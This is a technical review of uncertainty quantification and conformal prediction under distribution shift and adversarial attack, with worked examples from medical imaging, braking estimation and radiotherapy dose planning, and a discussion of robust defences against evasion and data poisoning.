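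Lee proposes the top feature's share as a warning that developers can compute before deployment. The share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the drop on these tasks, and 0.85 when he added eight datasets from other fields. But the sales office model had a share of 43% and lost almost nothing. The correlation was only 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for neural networks, so the warning seems specific to boosted trees. A simpler check is to look for main inputs whose meaning will change by next year, such as a document number.

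### Weighting the calibration cases

If the shift is a pure covariate shift, a developer can correct for it by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each case by the density ratio

w(x) = (frequency of x in use) / (frequency of x in calibration)

The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration cases at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is treated as infinite. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule. If the density ratio is known, coverage on the deployment data is at least 1 − α.

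Suppose four of the same 19 calibration stops were on wet roads, with errors of 3.5, 4.4, 5.8 and 9.2 m. If wet roads are going to rise from 20% of stops to 50%, each wet stop gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each dry one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. For a new dry stop, the total weight is 20, and the errors up to the threshold must hold 90% of that, or 18. The errors up to 5.8 m hold only 16.9, so the threshold moves up to 9.2 m. For a new wet stop, all 19 errors hold only 89% of the total weight, so four wet stops are too few and the 90% interval is infinitely long.

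Weighting therefore reduces the amount of usable data. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw². With 800 dry and 200 wet calibration stops, it gives 640 instead of 1,000. Bounds based on the largest weight can be far more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. For 1,000 cases, a bound that scales with the largest weight gives an effective size of about 48, while the formula gives roughly 800. The formula's figure is high because only about one calibration case in 2,000 falls in the region, so it is not evidence of good coverage there.

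Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% after the researchers resampled the test data to create one. Weighting with the true ratio brought coverage back to 90.8%. In practice a developer has to estimate the ratio, which requires a large sample of inputs from the new setting but no labels. The researchers trained a classifier to tell new inputs from calibration inputs and used p/(1 − p) as the weight, where p is the predicted probability that an input is new. Coverage with these estimated weights was 91.0%. One of their classifiers sometimes gave p = 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they limited p to between 0.01 and 0.99.

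That was a favourable test, with only five input features and a shift that one of the classifiers could represent exactly. Estimating a density ratio for medical images is much harder. Weighting cannot help a car that drives in snow if the calibration data contain no snow. For label shift, Angelopoulos and colleagues instead describe weights based on class frequencies. Computing them requires knowing the class frequencies in deployment.

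### When each class looks different

A new scanner can change how benign and malignant lesions look without changing how common they are. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, note that density-ratio weighting is not generally enough in this situation, because the probability of malignancy for a given image may change too. Their alternative takes unlabelled images from the new setting and labels them with the classifier's predictions where it is confident and at random where it is uncertain. Random labels tend to fit the images badly, which raises the threshold and enlarges the prediction sets.

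The test used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a coverage target of 80% and growing amounts of noise and other changes to the images. Each table cell gives the coverage and the average prediction set size.

| Noise level | Calibrated on clean images | Repaired without labels | Calibrated on labelled noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.9%, 0.9 | 90.1%, 1.5 | 80.2%, 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 51.5%, 0.9 | 90.9%, 3.8 | 79.8%, 2.3 |
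| 1.5 | 30.0%, 0.8 | 78.4%, 4.8 | 80.0%, 5.1 |

The repair restored most of the lost coverage, but its sets were larger than necessary at moderate noise. It was also unreliable, reaching only 53% coverage on handwritten digits with the strongest noise. Calibrating on labelled images from the new setting kept coverage within half a percentage point of the target in every reported case. A hospital that can label a few hundred scans from its new scanner should usually do that first, because fresh calibration cases restore the guarantee whatever the kind of shift. The new sets will be larger if the model performs worse on the new scans.

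### Gradual drift and the total-variation bound

Many shifts are gradual, and recent cases are then more relevant than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, allow a developer to choose weights w_i between 0 and 1 in advance, such as 0.99 for the latest case, 0.99² for the one before, and so on. They prove a limit on the resulting loss of coverage:

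loss ≤ Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole data sequence before and after case i and the new case swap places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For independent cases, d_i is at most twice this distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

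Suppose that brake wear moves the distribution by 0.0001 with each stop. If 1,000 calibration stops are weighted equally, their average distance from the current distribution is 0.05, and the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 10 percentage points. If the weights are instead 0.99, 0.99² and so on, starting with the most recent stop, the bound allows a loss of only 2 points. However, this weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 200, so coverage depends more on which stops happen to be in the calibration set.

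These weights do not require estimating a density ratio. Unlike density-ratio weights with estimation errors, they also keep the full guarantee if there is no drift. However, a developer rarely knows the distances, so the bound is better for deciding which cases to favour than for certifying a level of coverage. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that uses only the distances between the model's errors. A change in features that the model ignores does not weaken this bound, which may partly explain why one pandemic affected the eight supply-chain tasks so differently.

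### Adjusting the threshold as answers arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about the data and correct the miscoverage rate after each outcome. At time t the system builds its set using a working rate α_t. It then checks whether the set missed, with err_t = 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

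The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With a target of α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a set that contains the truth raises α_t by 0.001, making the next set slightly smaller, and a miss lowers it by 0.009.

The long-run guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If α_t falls below 0, the next set includes every answer, so it can't miss and α_t must rise. If α_t goes above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and α_t falls. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change over T steps is γ times the sum of all the differences α − err_t, so that sum can't grow without limit. Dividing by γT gives

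|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the right side is 0.91/100 = 0.0091, so the average miss rate is between 9.1% and 10.9% however the data change. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, the limit is about 1.8 percentage points.

They tested the method on predictions of stock-market volatility, including during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive sets kept close to 90% coverage in windows of 500 trading days, while a fixed α drifted far from it. (The four stocks they show in the main comparison are ones where the fixed version clearly failed, but the adaptive version did well on all 12 they examined.)

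The guarantee applies to the average over time, not to any particular moment. A system that output every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would also miss exactly 10% of the time. For a more realistic example, suppose that 500 of 10,000 stops happen on isolated patches of ice and the intervals for all 500 miss. The average miss rate is still 10% if 500 of the other 9,500 intervals miss. The update also comes after the error. If a sudden change makes every interval miss, α_t takes 12 misses to fall from 0.1 to below 0, and each miss could be a collision. A larger step reacts sooner but makes the sets swing between too small and too large. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one. Gibbs and Candès also prove results about coverage at single steps, but only for a simplified model in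 which the shift is small.

The update also needs the true answer before the next prediction, or soon after it. A car that brakes to a halt can measure its stopping distance within seconds. A hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and it never gets one for most lesions that the system calls benign. If the system updates only on biopsied cases, it controls the miss rate among those cases, not among all patients. *ELLIPSE* (Dong, Chung and colleagues, 2026) rejects online conformal methods for a stair-climbing robot because the true answer is the path the robot should have taken, and finding it usually requires a person to annotate the data. The network's uncertainty was well calibrated on training data but overconfident on test data, so *ELLIPSE* recalibrates it on held-out data before deployment. This relies on the held-out errors resembling those in use.

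Even when true labels arrive promptly, adaptive conformal inference can produce prediction sets too large to be useful. In Lee's three worst supply-chain tasks, it raised coverage by 48 to 72 points. For shipping condition, the sets held about 30% of the 45 possible labels. For sales group, they held 74% to 89% of 459 labels, too many to help anyone choose one. Retraining the model every quarter addressed the cause more directly. It raised coverage by 19 points for shipping condition, but only from 0% to 2% for sales group.

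### Classes that the calibration data lack

A prediction set can't contain a label that isn't on the system's list. If 3% of a hospital's patients have a kind of tumour that needs a label the scan reader lacks, coverage for those patients is zero, even if every set lists all the known labels. With 90% coverage for everyone else, overall coverage is 87.3%. Ngnie confirms in *CP-POL + PPI* that the usual conformal guarantee no longer holds when the labelled data contain only some of the classes.

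The methods that correct for other shifts don't solve the problem of a new class. Weighting fails because the calibration data contain no cases of that class to weight. Adaptive conformal inference would respond to the misses by enlarging the prediction sets, which could bring average coverage back to 90% by covering more of the other patients, without helping anyone with the new tumour. If more than 10% of patients had the new tumour, the method couldn't reach 90% even on average, because its proof assumes that a set containing every known class never misses.

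Ngnie proves that detecting the new class from the images is impossible without assumptions about how new classes differ from old ones. For example, if the new tumour looks exactly like a harmless cyst, scans from a hospital with the tumour and from one with only cysts would be indistinguishable, so any detector would raise alarms equally often at both. If the new class looks different, a detector can work, and Ngnie combines a calibrated test for novelty with ordinary conformal sets for the known labels.

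High confidence cannot safely replace such a test. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on sequences from those classes and 60 others. Among the sequences classified with a confidence of at least 0.9, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time. A hospital can look for unknown classes more directly by having specialists examine a random sample of cases, including those the system is confident about. If they find no new class in 300 cases, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that new classes make up less than about 1% of the total.

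## Can an attacker make the uncertainty estimates wrong?

An uncertainty method that copes with accidental changes in the data, such as those caused by a new scanner or a snowfall, may still fail against an attacker, who looks for the change that does the most damage. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters inputs while the system is in use, for example by tampering with a scan file on its way to the model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training or calibration data, for example by changing labels.

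The attacker may want the stated uncertainty to be too low or too high. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) calls these overconfidence and underconfidence attacks. In a hospital, for example, an overconfidence attack leads staff to accept answers that a doctor should have checked, while an underconfidence attack sends doctors so many cases that the system stops being useful.

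### Wrong confidence with the right label

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, altered ImageNet photographs so that networks kept their predicted labels but became less confident when they were right and more confident when they were wrong. In one test, no colour value changed by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or slightly more than one of the usual 256 brightness levels. The network, an EfficientNet, was 77.67% accurate before and after the attack, but almost all of its most confident 20% of answers were now wrong.

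The main measure is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible confidence threshold. For this network, the attack raised it from 6.9% to 55.3%. The worst possible ranking gives every wrong answer higher confidence than any correct one, which produces an average of e(1 + ln(1/e)), where e is the share of all answers that are wrong. With e = 0.223, that is 55.8%, so the attack made the ranking almost as bad as possible. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

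| System | No attack | Changes up to 0.0005 | Changes up to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% |
| EfficientNet, trained on attacked images | 7.3% | 14.5% | 57.0% |
| One ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| MobileNet | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% |
| MobileNet, 30 dropout passes | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.3% |

Ensembles and training on attacked images roughly halved the damage from the smallest changes, but neither helped much against the larger ones. These figures are for an attacker who knows the whole network. An attacker who could see only the predicted labels did less harm, raising EfficientNet's average to 18.5% with changes of up to 0.005. The attacker also has to know, or guess well, which of the network's predictions are correct.

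Calibration can fail just as badly. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, work out the largest calibration error that an attacker can cause without changing any labels. With accuracy a and K classes, the worst case gives every wrong answer a score of 1 and every right answer a score barely above 1/K, the lowest that can still win. The calibration error is then

(1 − a) · 1 + a · (1 − 1/K) = 1 − a/K

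An attacker can make a classifier's confidence scores wrong without changing its predicted labels, by altering inputs so that confidence falls on correct predictions and rises on wrong ones. For a three-class scan reader with 90% accuracy, this could raise the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, to as much as 0.70. Obadinma and colleagues tested attacks on confidence against convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, including on German traffic signs, and found that existing defences and recalibration methods still had serious limitations. Temperature scaling can't undo such an attack, because a single temperature raises or lowers confidence on all predictions together, and the attack has pushed some up and others down.

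### Can disagreement expose an attack?

Researchers once hoped that dropout would catch altered inputs because the model's predictions for them would vary across dropout passes. Ledda and colleagues recount that one such detector rejected 96% of altered CIFAR-10 images, with false alarms on 1% of normal ones. A later attack designed to evade the detector succeeded 98% of the time, although it needed unusually large changes to the images. A developer who tests a detector only against attacks that weren't designed to evade it will therefore overestimate its value.

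Ledda and colleagues reduced the uncertainty reported by dropout and by five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 without lowering accuracy. With the largest changes to the images they allowed, variance fell to about 10⁻⁶ for the ensemble and about 10⁻⁴ for a network trained with dropout. When they mixed in photographs of unfamiliar classes, the systems under attack began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles were the least robust method and dropout the most, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles resisted attack better than single networks.

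Galil and El-Yaniv measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, while Ledda and colleagues mainly measured how far the uncertainty could fall. The two studies also used different datasets and networks. Both methods failed in both studies, so neither result is a good reason to choose a method for its resistance to attack.

Attackers can also manipulate the uncertainty estimates of Bayesian models. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) trained a Bayesian neural network on handwritten digits and also showed it letters, for which it normally reported higher entropy (more uncertainty). Small changes to the images nearly removed the difference. Raising the entropy of digits was easier than lowering that of letters, so in a medical system, it may be easier to send doctors many false alarms than to hide an uncertain case.

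Arce and colleagues also attacked predictive variances. In a linear model with 700 training cases and unrelated inputs, they did not expect to raise the variance much, because nearly all of it was constant noise. A heteroscedastic network lacks this protection, since its noise estimate depends on the input. In a wine-quality experiment, attackers who knew only the seven most informative of 11 measurements came much closer to their target than those who knew only the seven least informative. Engineers with a limited security budget should therefore protect the most influential inputs first.

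### Raising the conformal threshold

Conformal coverage relies on the new case's score being equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. An attacker alters the input to make the true answer fit badly, which moves the answer's score towards the top rank and can push the answer out of the prediction set. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the altered input as no longer exchangeable with the clean calibration data. Recalibrating on the shifted data would work for a natural shift, but recalibrating on attacked cases protects only against attacks like those in the new calibration set.

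Robust conformal prediction instead raises the threshold to allow for the worst permitted change to the input. Suppose no permitted change can raise the true answer's nonconformity score by more than M. If that score was at most the ordinary threshold q on the clean input, it is at most q + M on the altered input. Using q + M as the threshold therefore keeps coverage at 1 − α or more.

The braking estimator had a threshold of 5.8 m. If an attacker can change the speed reading by at most 1 km/h, and this moves the predicted distance by at most 0.8 m, the threshold rises by 0.8 m to 6.6 m. For a prediction of 42 m, the interval widens from 36.2–47.8 m to 35.4–48.6 m. Cherenson and Panagou apply the same rule where there is no attacker. Their robots move differently once they adopt new safety margins, so the researchers raise the threshold by the largest increase in error that the new movement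 could cause.

A useful limit M on the score's change is harder to find for an image network, because a tiny change to the image can move the score from near 0 to near 1. Gendler and colleagues solved this in 2022 by averaging the score over many copies of the image, each with different random noise. Similar images have similar noisy copies, so the average changes slowly. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and ε the maximum size of the attacker's change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Then Φ⁻¹ of the average score rises by at most ε/σ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

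For example, suppose ε is 0.125, σ is 0.25, and the threshold for the average score is 0.90. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28. Adding ε/σ, which is 0.5, gives 1.78, so the new threshold is Φ(1.78), or 0.963. If the score is one minus the label's probability, the set now includes labels with an average probability of at least 3.7%, instead of at least 10%.

### The cost in set size

*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) shows that this guarantee holds only for the exact average over all possible noise, while software can average only a finite number of noisy copies. With 1,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of failure for each bound, the average may be off by 0.059. The corrected rule allows for that error both before and after the shift, which raises the threshold in the example from 0.90 to 1.05. No score exceeds 1, so every prediction set then contains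 every label. With 10,000 copies, the threshold is 0.99.

In experiments by Yan and colleagues, the corrected method gave sets containing every label. They reduced the sizes by transforming the scores so that fewer lie just above the threshold, and by training the network with robust sets in mind. At best, this made the sets 4.36 times smaller on CIFAR-10 (about 2.3 of 10 labels), 5.46 times smaller on CIFAR-100 (about 18 of 100) and 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet (about 59 of 1,000), though the ImageNet sets are still too long for most users.

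*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) got smaller sets by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of only their average. Suppose the average is 0.5. The change in the example could raise it to 0.69 if half the copies score 0 and half score 1, but couldn't raise it at all if every copy scores 0.5. The advantage over the 2022 method grew with the size of the permitted change.

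Other work avoids the noise or reduces the computation. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses verifiers, programs that calculate limits on a network's output over a region of inputs. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) replaces the separate bounds for each case with one, and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy per input. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), which covers network intrusions, computes the score from features that the attacker can't affect, so M is zero. However, it identifies those features by experiment, so the guarantee depends on whether the experiments identified them correctly.

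These guarantees usually cover only very small changes to the input. If the limit is a change of length 0.125, a change spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image can alter each by only about half a brightness level. Turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1.73, almost 14 times the limit. These guarantees therefore don't cover a sticker on a road sign.

### Poisoned calibration data

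There is a simple defence against poisoned calibration scores. Suppose there are 1,000 scores and the threshold for 90% coverage is the 901st smallest. An attacker who wants the prediction sets to miss the true value more often replaces m high scores with low ones. The score now at rank 901 was at rank 901 − m in the clean data, so the threshold is too low.

The developer can use rank 901 + m instead. At most 900 clean scores are below the clean threshold, and the attacker can add at most m more, so at most 900 + m of the poisoned scores are below it. The score at rank 901 + m is therefore at least as high as the clean threshold, whichever cases the attacker replaced. This works up to m = 99, because there are only 1,000 scores. The coverage figures below assume no ties.

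| Scores replaced | Lowest average coverage at rank 901 | Rank with the defence | Average coverage with the defence and no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 901 | 90.0% |
| 20 | 88.0% | 921 | 92.0% |
| 50 | 85.0% | 951 | 95.0% |
| 99 | 80.1% | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The defence can tolerate fewer replaced scores when the coverage target is stricter. For 99% coverage, the threshold is already at rank 991, so the defence can tolerate only nine. The defence also protects coverage but not set size. If an attacker replaces 50 scores with enormous ones, those scores fill ranks 951 to 1,000. The defended threshold is then one of the attacker's scores, and every prediction set could contain every possible answer.

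The rank rule assumes that the attacker can give a case any score. Zargarbashi and colleagues calculate the worst threshold that a limited attacker, such as one who can change only k labels, could cause. On CIFAR-10 with a small calibration set, two changed labels reduced coverage from 89.7% to 85.9%. Their corrected threshold restored coverage to 90.1%, but the average prediction set on clean data grew from 1.41 to 1.62 labels. Users can combine this threshold with the group's protection against altered inputs.

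### Poisoned training data

Poisoned training data don't break the coverage guarantee if the calibration data are clean, because the guarantee holds for any fixed model, however bad. They can still make the prediction sets much larger, or change the set that a particular patient gets. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) points out an exception. An attacker who knows the calibration cases could make the model behave differently on them than on new cases, which would break the exchangeability that the guarantee requires.

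Their defence divides the training data into parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and scores a label by the share of classifiers that vote for it. One poisoned case affects only one classifier. The defence also divides the calibration data, builds a prediction set from each part, and keeps the labels that appear in enough of the sets. The aim is to guarantee, for an individual prediction, that the attacker can't remove any label from its set. They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with a coverage target of 90%.

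| Poisoned data | Poisoned cases | Sets that provably lose no label | Average set size | Coverage on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 4 of 1,000 | 93% | 0.94 | 90.2% |
| Training | 4 of 50,000 | 34% | 3.18 | 90.7% |
| Both | 3 of each | 31% | 3.41 | 92% |

A major drawback of protecting the training data is that each of the 100 classifiers learns from only about 500 images. In the calibration result, a label needs at least 18 votes from the 22 parts, so even a unanimous label is safe against only four poisoned cases. The rank rule tolerates 99 poisoned cases, but it protects average coverage, not the prediction set of any one patient. The voting rule's binomial calculation assumes that the 22 sets miss the true label independently. This is doubtful because all the sets are for the same image, although the measured coverage was close to the target.

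### Who justifies the limit on the attack?

All these guarantees depend on a limit on the attack, either the largest change to an input or the largest number of poisoned cases. The calibration data can't supply this limit, so someone has to justify it from how the system is built and who has access to it. Suppose 20 annotators each labelled 50 of the 1,000 calibration scans. If the hospital can argue that at most one annotator is dishonest or has a stolen account, then m, the maximum number of poisoned cases, is 50 and the threshold belongs at rank 951. If two might be, m is 100, and no finite threshold guarantees 90% coverage.

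Limits on how much an attacker can alter an input are often harder to justify. An attacker who can write to the image files has no reason to stop at a change of length 0.125. If the scanner digitally signed each file, the hospital could reject files altered after signing, which may protect patients more than a larger threshold would. Signatures can't help a car when the road sign itself has been altered, because the camera's image file is authentic.

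## What is gained by combining the methods?

Combining the methods can produce intervals that have guaranteed average coverage and are wider where errors are likely to be larger. An ensemble or a variance output sets the relative widths, and a conformal step sets the overall miss rate. Without the conformal step, the intervals have no guaranteed coverage. Conformal prediction with the simplest score guarantees average coverage but gives every interval the same width.

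### Dividing errors by the predicted standard deviation

The usual combination is the normalised score, which measures each error in predicted standard deviations:

s = |y − μ(x)| / σ(x)

The developer computes this score for every calibration case, takes the conformal threshold q as usual, and gives each new input the interval μ(x) ± q·σ(x). The coverage theorem holds no matter how bad σ is, as long as the developer fixed μ and σ without using the calibration cases.

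In the earlier example, five networks together predicted a stopping distance of 40 m with a variance of 6 m², or a standard deviation of 2.45 m. If the standard deviations were right and the errors Gaussian, multiplying the standard deviation by 1.64 would give 90% coverage, with an interval of 36.0 to 44.0 m. If the stops used for calibration instead give a factor of q = 2.3, the interval is 34.4 to 45.6 m.

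A q of 2.3 means the standard deviations are too small by a factor of 1.4 for 90% intervals. To find out why, the developer can compute q at other coverage levels. For Gaussian errors with correct standard deviations, q is 1.28 at 80% and 2.58 at 99%. If q is about 1.4 times the Gaussian value at each level, the standard deviations are probably all too small by the same proportion. If the ratio grows with the coverage level, a few errors are much larger than the network predicted.

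Rescaling the variances first is unnecessary because doubling every standard deviation would halve q and leave the intervals unchanged. Only the variances' relative sizes matter, and the conformal step can't correct those.

### What a poor variance costs

Suppose half of a car's stops are on dry roads, where errors have a true standard deviation of 1 m, and half are on wet roads, where it is 3 m. The errors are Gaussian, and the developer has enough calibration stops to get exactly 90% coverage overall.

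| Stated standard deviation, dry and wet | q | Dry roads | Wet roads | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m and 3 m (correct) | 1.6 | ±1.6 m, 90% covered | ±4.9 m, 90% covered | 3.3 m |
| 1 m and 1 m | 3.8 | ±3.8 m, 100% | ±3.8 m, 80% | 3.8 m |
| 0.5 m and 3 m | 2.6 | ±1.3 m, 81% | ±7.8 m, 99% | 4.6 m |
| 3 m and 1 m | 3.8 | ±11.5 m, 100% | ±3.8 m, 80% | 7.7 m |

In the third row, the network understates the noise on dry roads only. The conformal step then widens all the intervals, so those for wet roads are far wider than necessary, while coverage on dry roads is still below 90%. The intervals in the last row have the same coverage as constant-width intervals but are twice as wide on average. A developer should therefore compare normalised intervals with constant-width ones on held-out data before adopting them, and check coverage in each group that matters.

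Using disagreement among ensemble members as σ is risky if the networks share a mistake. In the earlier wet-road example, the intervals would be only a few centimetres times q, even though every prediction is 20 m short. Adding a small constant to every σ prevents the narrowest intervals, but it doesn't reveal the shared error.

### Radiotherapy doses

*A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction* (Brodeur, Charest and Archambault, 2026) combined an ensemble with conformal prediction for planning radiotherapy. Its 16 networks, trained on 200 patients with head and neck cancer, predicted the radiation dose, in grays (Gy), in every voxel, a small cube of the scan. The ensemble's mean was the prediction and its standard deviation was σ. The networks did not predict noise, so σ measured only their disagreement.

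The intervals apply to voxels, but voxels from one patient are not exchangeable with those from another. The researchers therefore gave each calibration patient a single score. Using the largest voxel score in the body guarantees at least a 90% probability that a new patient's intervals contain the reference plan's dose in every voxel. Using the 90th percentile of the voxel scores instead guarantees the same minimum probability that the intervals contain that dose in at least 90% of voxels.

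They randomly split 100 other patients into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing, and repeated the split 25 times. They also tried separate thresholds for the tumour target, the organs at risk and the rest of the body. The table gives the median interval width in Gy.

| Score per patient | Thresholds | Divided by σ? | Organs at risk | Tumour target | Rest of body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest voxel score | One | No | 56.1 | 45.5 | 43.9 |
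| | One | Yes | 80 | 50.4 | 69 |
| | One per region | No | 36.5 | 24.8 | 43.9 |
| | One per region | Yes | 40 | 23.3 | 55 |
| 90th percentile | One | No | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| | One | Yes | 15.5 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| | One per region | No | 15.4 | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| | One per region | Yes | 14.6 | 8.1 | 12.6 |

Every version met its guarantee for 89% to 91% of test patients on average. The theorem predicts this for random splits of one dataset, so the interval widths are more informative. With the largest voxel score, the intervals covered nearly 100% of voxels and were too wide to be useful. The researchers limited doses to 0–80 Gy, so an interval 80 Gy wide carries no information.

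When a patient's score was the largest voxel score, dividing by σ mostly widened the intervals, because one badly underestimated σ is enough to raise that score. If the prediction is wrong by 10 Gy in a voxel where the networks differ by 0.1 Gy, the score is 100. With a threshold of 100, any voxel where the networks differ by 0.4 Gy gets an interval 80 Gy wide. The 90th percentile is not affected by such isolated voxels, and when it was used as the score, dividing by σ narrowed the intervals in every region.

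In the tumour target, dividing by σ alone or using a separate threshold alone reduced the interval width from 17.9 to 8.6 Gy, and doing both reduced it only slightly further, to 8.1 Gy. Once the region was known, the networks' disagreement apparently added little. In the rest of the body, which is much more varied, dividing by σ narrowed the intervals from 19.2 to 12.6 Gy even with separate thresholds. Only separate thresholds guarantee coverage in each region, but even with them, the probability that all three regions reach their target coverage could be as low as 70%.

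Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that even the narrower intervals may be too wide for clinical use. Part of the width comes from legitimate differences between plans. A doctor may sacrifice one of a patient's two parotid (salivary) glands to spare the other, so each gland's interval must include both low and high doses. Together, the intervals then also allow a high dose to both glands, which no doctor would accept. The 90th-percentile guarantee could also leave every voxel of a small organ uncovered.

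### Conformalised dropout

Dropout passes can supply the relative widths too. In *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization*, Nava, Johny and colleagues (2026) took an interval between two percentiles of the passes' predictions and moved the percentiles outwards until the intervals covered 80% of calibration cases. They tested this on five tabular datasets, with 562 training, 188 calibration and 250 test cases in each of 20 runs. Each table cell gives the coverage and the average width.

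| Data | Plain dropout | Conformalised dropout | Constant-width conformal | Conformalised quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 67%, 0.61 | 81%, 0.84 | 87%, 1.05 | 81%, 0.76 |
| Graphics kernel speed | 53%, 0.52 | 77%, 0.93 | 85%, 0.65 | 80%, 0.74 |
| Superconductors | 45%, 0.45 | 80%, 1.09 | 79%, 1.12 | 81%, 1.00 |
| Blog comments | 50%, 0.30 | 80%, 0.64 | 83%, 0.32 | 81%, 0.51 |
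| News popularity | 68%, 0.45 | 81%, 0.62 | 83%, 0.91 | 74%, 0.35 |

The conformal step repaired dropout's poor coverage, but the spread of the passes was not a reliable guide to the size of the errors. On the blog data, the conformalised dropout intervals were twice as wide as constant-width ones and had slightly lower coverage. Quantile regression gave narrower intervals on all five datasets, though it fell short of the target coverage on one. Nava and colleagues point out that their method can change the coverage level without retraining, which quantile regression can't do. However, an interval made from percentiles of the passes can't extend beyond the most extreme pass, so if the truth lies outside all the passes in more than 20% of cases, no choice of percentiles gives 80% coverage. Multiplying the spread by a factor avoids that problem.

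*Robust Uncertainty Quantification Using Conformalised Monte Carlo Prediction* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2023) combines dropout with conformal methods. It stops the dropout passes once their variance has settled, which on CIFAR-10 took about 500 passes on average instead of 1,000 and halved the time per image. On five regression datasets with a 90% target, the combined method's coverage was 93% to 98%, compared with 90% to 96% for conformalised quantile regression alone.

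Coverage above the target usually means wider intervals than the target requires, though Bethell and colleagues count the higher coverage as an improvement. The guarantee is also doubtful because, as the paper describes the algorithm, the threshold comes from the scores of the ordinary network, while dropout runs only at prediction. The calibration scores and the new score therefore come from different predictors and are not exchangeable. Each calibration set was 2% of the test set, which for the dataset of 506 houses is probably fewer than the nine cases a 90% guarantee needs.

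### Temperature scaling before conformal prediction

A hospital may want both a calibrated score and a conformal set for the same scan. It seems natural to fit the temperature first and then build the sets from the calibrated probabilities. Dabah and Tirer tested this with three kinds of set: LAC, which applies a cutoff to each label's probability; APS, which adds up probabilities from the most likely label down; and RAPS, which adds a penalty for large sets to APS. The table gives average set sizes before and after temperature scaling, at 90% coverage. The last column gives the average distance from 90% coverage under APS, in percentage points, for the 5% of classes that were furthest from it.

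| Network | Temperature | LAC | APS | RAPS | Class gap, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 2.98 → 4.27 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 | 5.0 → 2.4 |

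Overall coverage stayed at 90% throughout. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, APS sets grew for a third of the images and did not change for about half, so a few extreme cases don't explain the increase. *Entropy Reweighted Conformal Classification* (2024) notes that Xi and colleagues also found larger sets after calibration. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) found that temperature scaling did not consistently shrink sets on a small aerial image dataset.

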